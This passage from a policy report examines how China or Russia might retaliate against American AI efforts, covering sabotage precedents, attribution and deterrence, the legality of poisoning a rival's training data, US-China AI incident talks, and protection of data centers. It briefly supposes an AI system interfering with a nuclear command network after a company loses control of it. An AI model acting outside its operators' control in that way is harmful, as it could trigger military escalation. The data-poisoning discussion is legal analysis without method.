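Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the best-known destructive response to an embargo. That summer, the United States had cut off Japan's oil, about 80 percent of which came from America. But Japan was fighting a large war and had no good substitute for American oil. China, by contrast, makes its own AI chips, although they are worse, and has been slow to buy the American ones it can get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

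American sabotage of a Chinese AI project would be a more direct provocation. A possible precedent is Iran's response to Stuxnet, a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In August 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and over the following months others repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. American officials blamed Iran for both. Neither attack targeted nuclear technology, so a Chinese response to sabotage might not target AI either. But Stuxnet may not have been Iran's main reason for the attacks, because Iran was also under heavy sanctions and someone had recently wiped computers at its oil ministry.

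China has responded less violently to hacking that it blames on the United States. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged National Security Agency employees on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games and local infrastructure. China might also never notice the sabotage. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, write in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that the United States let the Soviet Union obtain tampered software in the early 1980s, and that the software eventually caused a major pipeline disaster. Some historians doubt that the disaster happened.

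A visible jump in military AI might frighten a rival into attacking, though the attack would be preventive rather than retaliatory. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to strike back with. American officials in the early 1960s and Soviet officials in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear program, but neither government went ahead. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, American forces have used AI to help choose targets in Iran. No Chinese or Russian attack is known to have followed. Iran hit Amazon's data centers, but only after the war had begun.

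Of these provocations, a crisis over Taiwan seems the most likely to bring a destructive Chinese response, and it could start for reasons unrelated to American AI policy. The closest precedent is mild. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters, and hackers knocked Taiwanese government websites offline and put insults to Pelosi on screens in convenience stores. A blockade or an invasion would be far more serious, and Volt Typhoon's years of work suggest that China has prepared to disrupt American infrastructure in that event.

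Within hours of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia hacked a network owned by Viasat, a California technology company, disabling tens of thousands of satellite modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the hack to Russia. The hack seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian military communications, but it also cut off customers elsewhere in Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. A clash with NATO could lead to more such attacks. According to MarineLink, some US intelligence analysts increasingly fear that Russia will test NATO's mutual defense pact, and Western officials think destroying undersea cables could be a critical part of such a test.

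### Why doubt about the culprit weakens threats

A threat of punishment deters only a government that expects its victim to identify it and punish it. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if punished. If it sees a 90 percent chance of punishment, its expected loss is 36, which outweighs the gain. At 20 percent, the expected loss is only 8, so the attack is worthwhile. To deter it at those odds, the victim would have to threaten a punishment of more than 50, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would carry out so harsh a threat on uncertain evidence.

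Wrongful blame weakens deterrence further. If the same government thinks it has a 15 percent chance of being punished for somebody else's attack or an accident, attacking raises its risk of punishment only from 15 to 20 percent, and the punishment would have to exceed 200 to deter it. A country that treats every broken cable as sabotage may therefore deter less than one that waits for evidence.

Proving who was responsible for an attack can take a long time. Corn and Jensen also mention the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when the United States was still neutral. German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor to stop supplies from reaching the Allies, and an international commission did not formally hold Germany responsible until 1939.

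Modern investigators are usually faster, especially when the stakes are high. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attribution gets easier as attacks get bigger, because victims spend more on investigating and a complicated operation gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. Germany blamed Russia for the Leipzig airport attack within weeks, and closed a Russian consulate in Bonn and a cultural center in Berlin. If Lindsay is right, threats of punishment should work better against an attack that would cripple American AI than against a single fire or a broken cable. But those threats don't help much against a long series of small attacks.

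### Warning a government that its plans are known

A government can also try to stop covert action by showing the other side that it knows about the activity. Britain and Norway hoped that taking their findings about GUGI's Arctic exercise to Moscow would make Russia hesitate to use its new cable weapon. Norway's defense minister, Tore Sandvik, said any attempt on Norwegian infrastructure would be "detected and met with consequences", but did not say what they would be.

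The warning showed that the allies could follow those ships that time, but not that they could prove who had cut a cable if they missed the ships next time. Russia also learned something from it about what Western navies can see, which could help it hide better.

The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, gave Russia a broader warning in August 2026. He spent eight hours in Moscow and met Russian security officials, according to *What was the CIA doing in Moscow?* (Matthews, 2026). ABC News' *CIA director warned Russia not to attack NATO countries during Moscow trip* (2026) cites people familiar with the trip who said one of its purposes was to warn Russia against such an attack. One of them said Ratcliffe also raised Iran. Reuters was told that he also warned against escalating sabotage in Europe, but could not establish whether he mentioned cables.

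CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO* links Ratcliffe's trip to American assessments that Russia could test NATO. President Trump may have weakened the warning by calling the trip "semi-routine" and denying that it had to do with Russian aggression against the alliance. Vladimir Putin's spokesman said Ratcliffe had not met Putin. If Russia never tests NATO, outsiders won't know whether Ratcliffe dissuaded it or it had no plan to do so.

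Earlier warnings had mixed results. Ratcliffe's predecessor, William Burns, went to Moscow in November 2021 to tell Putin not to invade Ukraine, but Putin invaded three months later. The New York Times reported that after the parcel fires of July 2024, Burns and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned Putin's aides against starting fires on cargo planes, and that the plot then seemed to stop, at least for a while. Perhaps the second warning worked better because a sabotage plot depends more on secrecy than an invasion does.

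Exposure may even have helped Volt Typhoon, because its access can discourage the United States from defending Taiwan only if Washington knows about it.

### When cyber sabotage breaks international law

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other. A state may still use force with the Security Council's authorization, with the affected state's consent, or in self-defense against an actual or imminent armed attack. Most governments that have published a position on cyberattacks judge them by their effects. A hack that set fire to a data center would probably count as a use of force, while one that spoiled a training run probably would not. There is little state practice on this question. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

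A hack can also be illegal without being a use of force. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters each country is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. A hack that does damage breaks this rule only if the state responsible is trying to force a choice on the victim or take one away.

Corn and Jensen use these rules to assess whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to train AI. They argue that Chinese AI research is not itself an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defense. But they think it would not need to, because poisoning data is unlikely to amount to a use of force. It could still be a prohibited intervention, depending mainly on what the United States meant to achieve. They conclude that international law does not forbid cyber sabotage as such, any more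 than it forbids espionage, and that a carefully limited operation could be legal. They add that they are not recommending one.

China could use the same argument if it secretly corrupted an American model to slow down a competitor, saying that it was not coercing anyone. Corrupting the model and demanding an end to chip controls would look much more like coercion. Open retaliation may therefore violate international law more clearly than secret sabotage does.

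The argument is mainly about poisoned data, so it does little to excuse an attack that wrecks equipment or cuts off a city's power. It also gives little weight to the view of several governments, including France and Germany, that a cyberattack that causes damage in another country can violate that country's sovereignty even without force or coercion. Britain says there is no separate rule of this kind. China has told the United Nations that sovereignty applies in cyberspace, so it would have trouble defending sabotage in public, but it would more likely deny responsibility.

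A government may expel diplomats or impose many kinds of sanctions whether or not another state has broken international law. If one has, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. It may take them only against the state responsible, so it has to know which state that is.

### The US-China talks on AI incidents

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two militaries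 also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

The visit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the military talks and crisis arrangements could make the relationship more durable.

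The channel could be valuable if an AI system did something that looked like an attack. Shortly before the visit, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, for instance, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). A quick message that a company had lost control of its model might prevent a retaliatory strike.

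In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange notices about their weapons. She points out that those governments were reporting on their own arsenals. The most advanced AI models, however, belong to companies, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. Washington might therefore not know about an incident in time to tell Beijing.

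China has also cut off contact during crises. It canceled several sets of military talks after Pelosi's visit, and its defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The channel would also be much less useful against deliberate sabotage, because a government that denied an attack in public could deny it through the channel too.

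According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In AsiaOne's account, he did not mention the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how human control would work. Even if both sides keep the agreement, it won't prevent an attack that a person orders.

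The summit also left the most likely source of economic retaliation in place, since the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

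### Protecting the infrastructure

Protection can deter an attacker nobody can identify, because it reduces what the attack achieves. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of punishment gave an expected penalty of 8, too little to deter an attack worth 10. If backups and spare parts cut the attack's value to 5, the same threat would be enough.

American rules on undersea cables deal mostly with ownership and equipment. In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules to deny cable licenses by default to companies controlled by foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. The rules also restrict equipment the commission considers a security threat and require cable operators to have cybersecurity and physical security plans. These measures should make spying harder, but they would not stop a ship from damaging a cable by dragging its anchor. Operators pay to comply,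 and if the rules delay new cables, the network will have fewer backups.

Punishment for cutting cables is light. The main American law against it dates from 1888, and in 2025 it still set a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine for deliberate damage. In Finland, the Fitburg's captain received a prison sentence longer than the American maximum for damaging two cables.

The United States designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and as of June 2026 AI data centers did not have one of their own. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth, arguing that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate the whole AI sector, including models and chipmaking. Britain made data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

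Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its case for designation on four tests that CISA proposed. The sector's parts must serve a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and designation must bring real benefits. The test of debilitating disruption is the most debatable. At the current rate of growth, the country could replace the computing capacity of one very large data center within days, so losing one would hardly be debilitating. But the American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses of AI that strongly influence important decisions, and some of those could fail at once if several data centers failed.

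One objection is that data centers already fall partly under other sectors, such as communications and information technology, so another designation could add to the confusion. The designation may also achieve little without money and legal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to let the executive branch set security requirements, and the American Security Project wants more staff for CISA, which lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

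Designating AI as critical infrastructure might have some diplomatic value. In 2015 the United States, China and Russia all endorsed a nonbinding United Nations norm against unlawful cyberattacks that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so a designation would make it harder for Beijing or Moscow to claim that the norm did not cover AI. But Russia has hacked Ukrainian utilities since then, which shows that the norm can do little by itself.

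Security standards for data centers are also incomplete. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for data centers that do military and intelligence work, but the government had not produced them by June 2026, according to the American Security Project. Cloud services for federal agencies must meet physical security rules, while most other data centers face a mix of state laws, sector rules and voluntary guidelines. Federal law does not generally require background checks for people with access to AI data centers. Companies also generally do not have to report intrusions, so the government may not know how often they happen.

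The American Security Project puts the additional cost of cyber and physical defenses at $2 billion or more by 2030, less than 1 percent of what Amazon alone plans to spend this year. That estimate may be too low for an industry with so many sites. The group also wants at least $500 billion more for computing capacity, partly to provide backups. A fully duplicated data center needs a second set of chips, power equipment and cooling, and a company short of chips will be tempted to use the spare ones for regular work.

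Better basic security at data centers would be useful even if China and Russia never attacked. The American Security Project thinks physical attacks on data centers inside the United States are more likely to come from Americans than from foreign states, and says protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against them. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning against drastic hardening is a reason to be careful about moving secret projects into bunkers, but hardly a reason to avoid background checks or spare parts. Companies might object that strict standards would slow them down while competitors in China kept building.
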